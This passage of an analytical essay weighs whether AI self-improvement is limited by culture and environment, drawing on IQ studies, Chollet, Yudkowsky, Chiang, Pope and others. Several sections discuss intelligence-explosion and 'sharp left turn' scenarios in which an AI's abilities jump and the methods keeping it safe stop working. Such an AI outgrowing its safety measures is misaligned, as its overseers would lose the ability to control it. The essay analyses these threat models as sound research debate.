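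The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual thought a larger role. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote him as writing that innovation happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something. In a 2010 article, Pinker argued that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals evolved defences such as poison and speed over many generations, but people overcome them within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect and then building a trap or planning a hunt.

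Pinker accepts that people learn from each other. In his account, intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. A discovery is worth more to someone who can trade it or teach it. He and Henrich disagree about where new ideas come from. Henrich emphasises lucky errors and occasional experiments, which selective copying then spreads. He told Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, that "it's better to be social than smart" for producing complex tools.

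Pinker makes the good point that most changes to a working tool make it worse. If people changed a bow at random, they would spoil a great many bows for each improvement. Someone who can predict which changes are worth trying saves most of that effort. The wheel experiment offers some support for this. Students could arrange the weights in 20,736 ways, and they favoured positions that give a wheel better acceleration rather than choosing at random, even though they did badly when asked to compare wheels. The experimenters accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement.

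Henrich's equation is consistent with both views, because α and β depend on the learner as well as on the skill. He notes that people may be able to improve a simple skill through their own experience, so that the typical learner ends up better than the expert they copied. α is then negative, and the skill improves even with a single learner. Henrich thinks this rarely lasts in human crafts, because within a few generations people have made the improvements they can easily think of, and the rest are hard to find.

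How easy an idea is to think of depends on who is thinking. An AI that could regularly improve on the best existing method would not need a large population to make progress, at least until it too ran out of improvements it could find. The cassava case suggests that it might get stuck when harm takes years to appear, because even a better reasoner has to wait for the evidence or find a quicker test. Chemists found such a test for cassava and can now measure the cyanide in a batch within a day, using methods that many other people helped develop.

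## Whether exceptional ability brings exceptional achievement

Burke and Wills had ordinary human brains, so their deaths don't show what an extraordinary one could achieve. Chollet's 2017 essay considers people who have one. Yudkowsky quotes the argument in the reply that MIRI published, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If brains were what mainly limits problem-solving, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would gain extraordinary power.
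2. In practice, they don't.
3. Their circumstances must therefore be holding them back.
4. An AI with a superhuman brain would face the same circumstances, so it would probably do no better than a smart person.

An IQ score mostly shows how someone ranks against other people. The average is 100, and a score of 130 is in about the top 2%. Someone with an IQ of 160 isn't 60% more intelligent than average, so it is hard to say what achievement in proportion to IQ would mean. Researchers can still test whether, near the top of the range, more ability still brings more achievement.

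### The Nobel laureates Terman missed

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began selecting young people with high IQs and following their careers. According to Nature (2016), the group disappointed him by producing only a few esteemed scientists. He had also rejected two boys who later won Nobel prizes. One was William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and whose score of 129 was too low. The other, Luis Alvarez, had a doctorate in physics by the age of 25, according to Nautilus.

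*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold…* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) attributes this result to the rarity of the prize and the high IQ cut-off. If so, the result is weaker evidence than it seems that IQ has little to do with great science.

Suppose that children in the top 1% for IQ are 20 times as likely as other children to win a Nobel prize. Out of every 119 winners, 20 would come from the top 1% and 99 from everyone else. A study that admits only the top 1% would therefore miss about five out of six winners, even though IQ greatly affects each child's chances. The study would also probably include no winners. If a child outside the top 1% has a one in a million chance of winning, the 1,528 people Terman followed had about a 3% chance of including a winner.

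The missing laureates are therefore about what we should expect whether IQ matters a lot or hardly at all. They show that a great scientist doesn't need a score above Terman's cut-off, but a score below it can still be high, since only about 3% of people score 129 or higher.

### The top one in 10,000

The psychologist Julian Stanley suspected that Terman would have found both physicists with a reliable test of mathematical reasoning. Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes it as a planned 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four of the groups took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at about 12 or 13. Nearly all of them would have got nearly everything right on a test meant for their own age, so it would not have separated them.

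*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1% for ability, grouped into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have achievements such as a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow say that similar differences appear between people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality.

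SMPY's most extreme group is 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) tracked them to age 38. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) checked the results against 259 equally gifted people from a Duke University programme, followed to age 40.

| | SMPY group | Duke group | General population |
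| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have a doctorate | 44% | 37% | under 2% |
| Hold at least one patent | 15% | 9% | about 1% |

One person in the Duke group held 43 patents, another had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and a third made over $100,000 a year playing poker. The blog Information Processing (2019) discusses another group of 677 people whom researchers first tested at 13. Thirty-five years later, about 10% had reached what the researchers called eminence, for example as full professors at major research universities. The blog's guess for the general population is about one in a thousand.

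People with extreme scores achieve much more than others on average. Chollet could fairly reply that many people become professors, and that nobody in these studies has taken over the world. Most people in both of the most gifted groups had no doctorate and no patent. Boaz Barak, who agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone is rarely enough, points to William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

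The table may also exaggerate how much more the gifted contribute. A sprinter who is 1% faster than everyone else can win every race, but reaches the finish only about 1% sooner. Doctoral places and tenured posts also go to the highest-ranked candidates, so a small advantage in ability could win people many of these positions without adding nearly as much to what the world discovers.

### Whether the benefits level off

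Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the claim that ability helps only up to a point, often put at an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and fitted a straight line relating ability in youth to each later outcome, such as education, work or health. Depending on the outcome, the line accounted for between 0.2% and 26% of the differences between people, on average. Letting the line bend accounted for only another 0.1%.

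Brown and colleagues therefore found no sign of a plateau, but ability left most of the differences unexplained. Chollet's essay suggests that brains may develop problems at very high levels of intelligence, since people with very high IQs are more prone to certain mental illnesses. Brown and colleagues found no support for any downside to higher ability, but a representative sample contains very few extreme cases. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 66 of the 48,558 participants would have IQs above 145, and one or two above 160.

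*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined how able successful people are. It compared the military test scores of 59,387 Swedish men at 18 or 19 with their earnings from 35 to 45. The test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, according to CORDIS, the EU's research portal. Average ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at a score that about one person in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that family resources or luck more likely explain extreme success. NZ Herald cites earlier Swedish research in which the median chief executive of a large company was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability.

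These findings fit Chollet's view, but they don't show that greater ability stops raising earnings. Suppose every extra bit of ability raises a man's expected earnings, but a few men of ordinary ability inherit very well-paid jobs or get them by luck. These men will lower the average ability of the top 1%, even though more able men still earn more on average.

The Swedish scores also fall into only nine bands. On the standard version of this scale, the top band covers about the top 4% of people. A bright student and someone like von Neumann would both be in it, so the scores can't show what extreme ability adds.

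The plateau doesn't appear in Finland or Norway either. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) analysed very similar Finnish records and found that average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings scale. Of the best-paid 1% of men, 29% scored in the highest band. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found the same pattern in both, according to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö considered two possible explanations for the contrast with Sweden, differences in how the countries classify business income and in how hard future high earners tried on the test, but called the contrast a mystery.

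Income is only a rough guide here, because a self-improving AI has to make discoveries. Terviö also cites Finnish research on inventors, which found that about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test held patents, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

The most striking evidence for Chollet's view comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people. World-class adults had often been behind many of their peers when young, and had practised a wider range of disciplines.

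Some of these figures are less surprising than they look. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But even if every one of those children became a top earner, four out of five top earners would be other people. They also accept that, in broader samples, children who do better early tend to do better later. Their review gives good reason to doubt that childhood performance can identify the very best adults, but it offers less evidence about how much those adults' ability mattered by the time they did their best work.

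### How much opportunity adds

If circumstances hold able people back, equally able people with better opportunities should achieve more. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, tested this with contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students from around the world attempt the same six problems. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical papers later in life. But contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. At 2.6% per point, that gap is as large as the one associated with scoring about 16 points lower.

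Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) found an even larger gap in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, which links patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Poor children in the top 5% for maths were no more likely to become inventors than below-average pupils from rich families.

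Exposure to other inventors seems to be part of the reason. Children who moved to an area with many inventors in a particular technology became more likely to invent in that technology. A general difference in ability wouldn't explain why they invented in that technology rather than another.

This is strong evidence that human achievement depends on its setting, but its implications for a more able mind depend on how ability and opportunity combine. If the two multiply, someone with 3 units of ability and 2 of opportunity would achieve 6, and doubling their ability would raise that to 12. If whichever is scarcer limits achievement, the same person would achieve 2, and doubling their ability would change nothing.

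Chollet's argument needs the second rule, and he writes that our environment is currently the bottleneck. The Olympiad results fit multiplication better, because even among these exceptional students, those with higher scores published more papers. In the inventor data, high maths scores made a large difference to rich children's chances of becoming inventors but little difference to poor children's. A bottleneck that holds back a poor child needn't hold back an AI whose developers give it computers, scientific papers and interesting problems.

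### Discoveries that several people make at once

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each thought of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. Such cases suggest that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will soon make the discovery, and that it matters little who does.

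Cases like these support Chollet's view that progress comes from civilization as a whole. If Newton had died young, Europe would still have had calculus. But the people who nearly beat great scientists to their discoveries were usually exceptional too, so these cases don't show that ability was unimportant. Some scientists also had no close rival. Many physicists think general relativity would have taken much longer without Einstein.

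Shared discoveries also aren't necessarily inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples are reached by no one, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. Over 40% of the apples reached are therefore reached by more than one person, even though no particular apple was certain to be reached and more than a third are left on the tree.

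The apple example also shows how adding researchers can bring diminishing returns. Doubling the number of people from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of apples that at least one person reaches from 632 to 865, or by 37%. Once most of the apples are gone, progress depends on how soon new ones ripen.

Chollet writes that there is no sign that people currently have more opportunities than they have the cognitive ability to use. Yudkowsky replies that technology will presumably be more advanced in a hundred years, so people can't have used every opportunity they have now. Opportunities may come only in sequence, because each discovery makes the next one possible, but Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through that sequence much faster. It could if the steps consist mostly of thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

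### Why the human range says little about machines

In reply to Chollet, Aaronson names von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples show that a few extremely intelligent people have achieved extraordinary things. They don't show how often extreme intelligence leads to such achievement, since anyone can find three such people by starting from a list of great scientists. Yudkowsky gives a more important reply, that humans differ too little from each other for us to learn much about machines from those differences.

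None of these scientists had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that they can't have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If a new ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, and that person's children will mostly get an incomplete set. Natural selection therefore has little chance to build up complex abilities that only a few people have. On this view, Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, with small adjustments.

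A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose we could measure ability on a true scale, where an average person has 1 and the most able person ever has 1.2. Here are three possible rules for how much someone discovers:

| Ability | Discoveries level off | Discoveries rise steadily | Discoveries accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
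| 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 90 |

If *x* is ability, the formulas for output are 2*x*/(1 + *x*), 0.5 + 0.5*x*, and *e* to the power 0.5(*x* − 1). They give almost identical results within the human range. If luck typically moves a person's output up or down by half, researchers would need about 5,000 people with an ability of 1.2 to tell even the first formula from the third. At an ability of 10, the third formula gives about fifty times as much output as the first.

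The modest slope that Chollet sees among humans is equally likely under all three rules, so it doesn't support his inference that greater ability would add little, as in the first rule. Yudkowsky makes the same point about von Neumann, who could have been just as impressive in a world where a brain a hundred times larger would achieve vastly more.

The example is as much a problem for people who expect an intelligence explosion. Chalmers takes some encouragement from the difference between what Turing designed and what an average person could design. If Turing and the average person are both near 1 on the scale, comparing them can't show that the curve keeps rising to 10.

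The reply depends on the human range being narrow, and nobody has a true scale for checking that. If people ranged from 1 to 5, the three rules would give 1.7, 3 and 7.4 for the most able people, and a decent study could tell the rules apart. Yudkowsky's genetic argument makes a narrow range plausible but doesn't show how narrow it is, because the argument is about which parts a brain has, and people with the same parts may still differ a lot in what they can do with them.

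*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all intelligent beings on a single scale, because an AI can be outstanding at some tasks and fail at others that look easy. Barak expected an algorithm to reach 300 or the maximum score on an IQ test before long. If the paper is right, such a score would be little evidence of the algorithm's other abilities.

People also can't be copied or sped up, so no study of gifted humans can show what copying or speeding up a mind would do. If a mathematician needs 40 years of thinking to solve a problem, a program that did the same thinking a hundred times as fast would need less than five months. A company with one such program could run a thousand copies, but they would have to divide up the work. With the same training and similar ideas about where to look, they might duplicate each other's work even more often than Price's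 blindfolded pickers reach for the same apple.

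## From dependence on a setting to a limit on self-improvement

Chollet's argument about gifted people is only one way to get from the embedding claim to the limit claim. Other critics leave IQ scores aside and argue from dependence itself. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on its setting.
2. An AI's intelligence will depend on its setting too.
3. An AI can't get much better at solving problems unless its setting gets better.
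4. An AI can't improve its setting by itself, or can do so only slowly.
5. An AI therefore can't improve itself very far by itself, or can do so only slowly.

Critics tend to leave step 3 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Needing a setting and needing a better one

The navigators on the *Palau* and the cassava farmers of South America are good evidence for step 1. Step 2 is also true, but it is a weak claim. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of a language model on a server in the desert, which can do nothing without power. But a system that needs electricity doesn't necessarily need more of it for every improvement, since a better-designed program can do more with the same supply.

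Step 3 does not make this distinction. People need light to read, but they can learn to read faster under the same lamp. AlphaGo Zero needed computers and the rules of Go, but it started from scratch and surpassed the best human players within three days without any improvement in either. So step 3 is false as a general rule. It is more plausible when the missing information has to come from outside. For example, a farmer could not have discovered the cyanide in cassava just by thinking about its taste.

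Step 4 has to mean something different for each form of the limit claim:

| Form | What step 4 has to mean | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | An AI can't make its setting much better, however long it works | AI that builds better tools and keeps getting more capable by using them |
| Pace | The setting improves slowly, and an AI can't speed it up much | AI that gets experiments, chips or training data much sooner |
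| Location | Only many minds together can improve the setting | One system that makes a long series of advances without outside help |

The ceiling version is hard to reconcile with human history. Chollet himself says that people have been improving their setting for thousands of years.

### The chimpanzee objection

Yudkowsky uses that history in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. Chollet claimed that intelligence depends on its setting, and Yudkowsky answered, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps."

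The reply is that the argument proves too much. Chimpanzees depend on their forests, their food and each other, and the first humans depended on much the same things. If no animal can get far beyond its setting, humans would never have got far beyond chimpanzees. But they did, so at least one step of the argument must be wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks step 4 is wrong, because intelligent agents look for ways around their limits. He imagines a sceptic who says that no "superchimp" could expand its economy faster than the forest produces chimp food. That would have sounded sensible until some apes learned to farm. Such solutions can be hard to recognise in advance. Someone shown the design of an air conditioner in 1517 wouldn't have known that it could cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

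His example for AI is a system that can design proteins well enough to build its own biological machinery. He asks why it would still need most of what the human economy produces. It might not, but it would need human laboratories and suppliers until it had built that machinery, and the example doesn't show how long building it would take.

The objection is very effective against the claim that there is a ceiling. It is less effective against the claim about pace, since our species is at least 200,000 years old and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. It is also less effective against the claim about location, because no human got far beyond chimpanzees without other people's help.

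Yudkowsky's comparison also rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay responding to it, points out that chimpanzees don't dominate leopards, which sometimes kill them. Among other animals, more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more power. This suggests that humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees didn't, and leaves open whether there is another one above us.

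### The cultural answer

The best answer to Yudkowsky is that humans' lead over chimpanzees came from culture, not from individual brains. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) makes this argument in full. The main differences between individual humans and chimpanzees are that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others and cooperate much more. The enormous differences in power come from science and technology, which built up long after the human brain had evolved. Early humans could presumably have learned physics, but there was nobody to teach it.

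A comment on the chimpanzee essay quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably too strong, but even humans' early lead over chimpanzees came partly from culture. Another commenter replies that early members of our species already relied on cooking and grinding techniques they learned from each other.

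This answer defends the limit claim only in a revised form. If humans surpassed chimpanzees by improving their setting together, the limit is not fixed, but raising it may take a population.

Vinding goes further and calls the arrival of science and cumulative technology a "zero-to-one" step. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and everything after that is refinement. On this view, AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and one AI is unlikely to suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

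However, a different step could still happen for the first time. For instance, nobody has been able to copy an expert's mind, and a commenter on the chimpanzee essay suggests that this could be the next threshold. Refinements can also have enormous effects. Going from one working steam engine to a million changed the world far more than building the first.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide, which matters because a narrow range would make gifted people a poor guide to machines. A beginner is rated about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600, so humans span most of the range from beginner to perfection. But chess ratings have to level off near perfect play, because a player who never makes a losing mistake has little left to improve, and research has no known equivalent of perfect play.

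### An AI that starts with human culture

The cultural answer is less comforting about language models, because they start with much of what humans took thousands of generations to work out. That answer could mean that AI rises quickly to about the level of the culture it learns from and then slows down. A commenter on the chimpanzee essay doubts that modern training methods and computers would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet text to learn from. If so, some of AI's recent rapid progress comes from a stock of writing that developers can use only once.

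The other possibility is that AI adds to culture faster than people can. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a trained model may take minutes. One commenter, who attributes the human lead entirely to culture, concludes that speed is the only remaining difference and asks how fast an AI could build its own culture. For anyone who accepts the cultural explanation, then, how fast AI improves matters more than whether its improvement has a limit.

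The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many subjects and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities increased greatly although their brains hardly changed. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI won't repeat this jump.

Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which preserves some of what people learn. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Suppose a human brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

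These figures are only illustrative. Pope assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, and also assumes the fraction that culture passes on. If that fraction were one part in a billion, culture would be barely faster than evolution. Other animals also learn from their parents, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why only humans began to accumulate so much. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that a second jump came when people started farming, long after they had culture.

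Pope mainly argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old ones would save little. If each model takes ten times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together take only a ninth as much as the newest. Perfect reuse would save about 11%, far less than a factor of 100,000.

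However, this leaves out what models learn after training. When an agent's task ends and it loses what it worked out, it is rather like an animal whose knowledge dies with it. If developers found a good way to collect those lessons from many copies of a model and train the next model on them, AI could make a smaller version of the jump humans made.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. For example, an AI could run and analyse biology experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects this kind of takeoff to be less abrupt and less general than the human one, because an AI would need new data from each new subject. The essay therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that a fast takeoff can't happen.

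### Waiting for experiments

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that this need for data limits the pace of progress. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on cells take days, months or years because cells take time to grow and age. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

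Simulations help, but Kelly argues that they can run faster than what they simulate only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check the simulation against reality, which is no faster than before.

This argument works well for drugs and particles but less well for AI research. When researchers test a new way to train a model, they are testing a computer program, and faster chips speed it up without leaving anything out. Researchers still have to wait for large training runs and for factories to make the chips, so the argument supports some delay but doesn't show how much.

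*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how fast models improve from how fast they change the economy, which also depends on companies and people adopting them. Hospitals and drug trials could therefore remain slow while AI itself improves very rapidly.

Kelly also rejects a single scale of intelligence, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* does. If he is right, it makes no sense to say that intelligence as a whole grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion could still happen if machines became good enough at the skills that AI research needs.

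Kelly's case for a ceiling on intelligence is weaker. He argues that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. But the limit could be far above human intelligence. Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and he accepts that the chance of a singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses ours, is greater than zero.

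### Whether software can replace a civilization

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) puts more weight on the number of minds. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, he agrees with Chollet that recursive self-improvement is real but happens to civilization as a whole. For example, Isaac Newton's invention of calculus gave everyone after him a tool for inventing better tools, but it didn't make Newton himself more intelligent.

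To show how self-improvement can stop, Chiang describes a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run:

1. A programmer writes a better compiler and translates it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one translated it.
2. The programmer uses the new compiler to translate its own code again. Now it runs quickly too.
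3. The programmer repeats this, and gets an identical copy.

The improvement stops because the code stays the same and only the translation gets better. An AI that can program doesn't have this limitation, since it can rewrite the code. Chiang would reply that rewriting the code takes new ideas, which an isolated programmer is unlikely to keep producing, however long they have.

His evidence is that James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after describing the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs in DNA research. He doubts that AI versions of them running a hundred times as fast would have matched the world's molecular biologists. The example is weaker than it looks because the two of them would do as much thinking at that speed as 200 people, so what they achieved at normal speed doesn't show much about what they would achieve at the higher speed.

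Chiang accepts that AIs could replace human society, but thinks it might take billions of them. He argues that only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one physicist. But they could then copy that physicist. The copies wouldn't provide a variety of ideas, so Chiang's argument would be stronger if it relied on the need for variety rather than the rarity of talent.

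### An explosion made up of many minds

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas published in *Science*, starts from almost the same idea as Chiang's essay but reaches a very different conclusion. Chiang doesn't expect AIs to replace people as the source of innovation in the foreseeable future, while Evans and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun and expect hundreds of billions of AIs, and eventually trillions, to work alongside eight billion humans.

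They describe language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions. In each case, people formed a new kind of group that could do more than its members could alone, without any change to their brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand what the whole system did for the economy. They expect AI to continue this pattern, partly because agents can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

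We may not be able to learn much about AI from this pattern, however. People couldn't redesign their brains, so for thousands of years they could progress only by changing their groups and tools, whereas AI developers can improve the model and the organisation at the same time.

Evans and colleagues worry that people who expect a single godlike machine will design policies to prevent something that may never exist. They would rather build institutions in which AI systems and people check each other, as courts and branches of government do. These checks would not help much if one company ran most of the AI systems.

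### What the "self" includes

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Whether self-improvement is happening depends on the answer. A model's weights don't rewrite themselves. An AI company that uses its models to build better ones does improve itself, but that "self" includes thousands of employees.

Salvaggio suggests looking at the signals used to judge whether a system has improved, because each automated signal replaces someone's judgement. In programming, tests can often provide such a signal, which helps explain why Anthropic could say in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Tests are much less useful for deciding which research question is worth asking or when to give up on an approach.

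If nothing new enters the self-improvement loop, Salvaggio expects something like the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. More agents don't help much if they all run on the same model. The microphone comparison applies more to a model that grades its own essays than to one that runs experiments or uses a proof checker.

We can test the claim about location by listing the signals used by any AI that seems to be improving itself and checking which ones people still have to supply. If people have to supply fewer of them with each new model, AI is taking over work that the critics thought only a civilization could do.

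## What AI absorbs from human culture and what it misses

Chiang and other critics expect progress to come from a whole civilization rather than from one machine. One reply is that a language model trains on a civilization's written record, so it already contains much of what the critics call its setting. How strong this reply is depends on what the record leaves out and on what happens once developers have used all of the record.

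### What training on text transfers

Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for learning anything that makes text more predictable. Suppose a training text explains that people soak bitter cassava because the raw root contains cyanide. A model that has connected cassava with cyanide will predict the word "cyanide" better than one that has learned only grammar, so training strengthens the connection. The model learns how to make cassava safe, along with the chemistry and the history, because people have written about all three. It also learns mistakes that people have written down.

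Language models train on far more text than any person could read or hear. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million in ten years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. The child would need about one and a half million years to hear that many.

The comparison also shows how inefficiently models learn, since the child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that children learn by interacting with people and draw on much more than words. It may be fairer to compare training with evolution than with childhood, because evolution has already shaped the brain a child is born with. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions this idea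 but notes that no experimental evidence supports it yet.

Children can also test their guesses against the physical world. A toddler who wonders whether a cup floats can drop it in the bath. During training on text, an algorithm compares the model's predictions only with what someone wrote next.

An experiment with adults suggests how much this could matter. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked people to work out which of four objects turned on a machine, and whether one of those was enough or all were needed. Some people ran their own tests, and others watched someone else's. The rest proposed tests but saw only the results of tests someone else had chosen. When the machine needed a combination of objects, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests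 but saw the results of someone else's.

A model trained on a million lab reports is in roughly the same position as the people who watched, except that the reports explain why the researchers chose each test, while the watchers had to guess.

### Models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. A price, for instance, sums up a great deal about mines, factories and customers in a single number, leaving out most of the detail because a buyer doesn't need it. A large model similarly compresses an enormous body of text into something people can use. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a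 job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues think that culture grows because individuals can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. Print and markets can only spread what those individuals produce. The researchers don't expect larger models to acquire these abilities, though they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't. They also expect models to be least accurate about anything rare or new, because training aims at good average performance.

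Researchers who see large models as a cultural technology still think the models could help people add to culture. A model that covers every field may reveal connections that no one person has read widely enough to notice. Print was also only a means of transmission, and it helped transform science. So large models could greatly speed up progress even if they are only a cultural technology. This view is about where new ideas come from, and it gives little support to the claim that progress has a ceiling.

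The comparison with print works best for a model that only answers questions. Unlike a book, an agent can at least run code, see that it fails and try something else. AI systems have also proved theorems whose proofs did not appear in any human text.

Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, have since taken different positions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They think the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. They accept that their focus on language models leaves out important uses of AI, such as predicting protein shapes. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans and his co-authors describe language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active"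 but still expect an intelligence explosion. People who believe that models are made of human culture can therefore disagree about how far or how fast AI will improve.

### Imitation and innovation

Developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik's group tested whether models can do more than pass on what people already know. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which includes small extensions of existing knowledge, from innovation. If you have reached a shelf with a short ladder, inferring that a longer one will reach a higher shelf still counts as imitation. Drawing a circle by tracing the bottom of a teapot is an innovation if nobody has shown you the trick.

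The researchers gave children aged three to seven, adults and several language models problems such as how to draw a circle without a compass. For that problem, the choices were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. In the imitation version, the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass.

| | Picked the associated object (imitation) | Picked the object that would work (innovation) |
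| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 60% | 9% |

The group also used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds experimented with the blocks and worked out which ones mattered. The researchers then described the children's tests to language models, including ChatGPT, and the models did badly. Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to innovate as a small child does.

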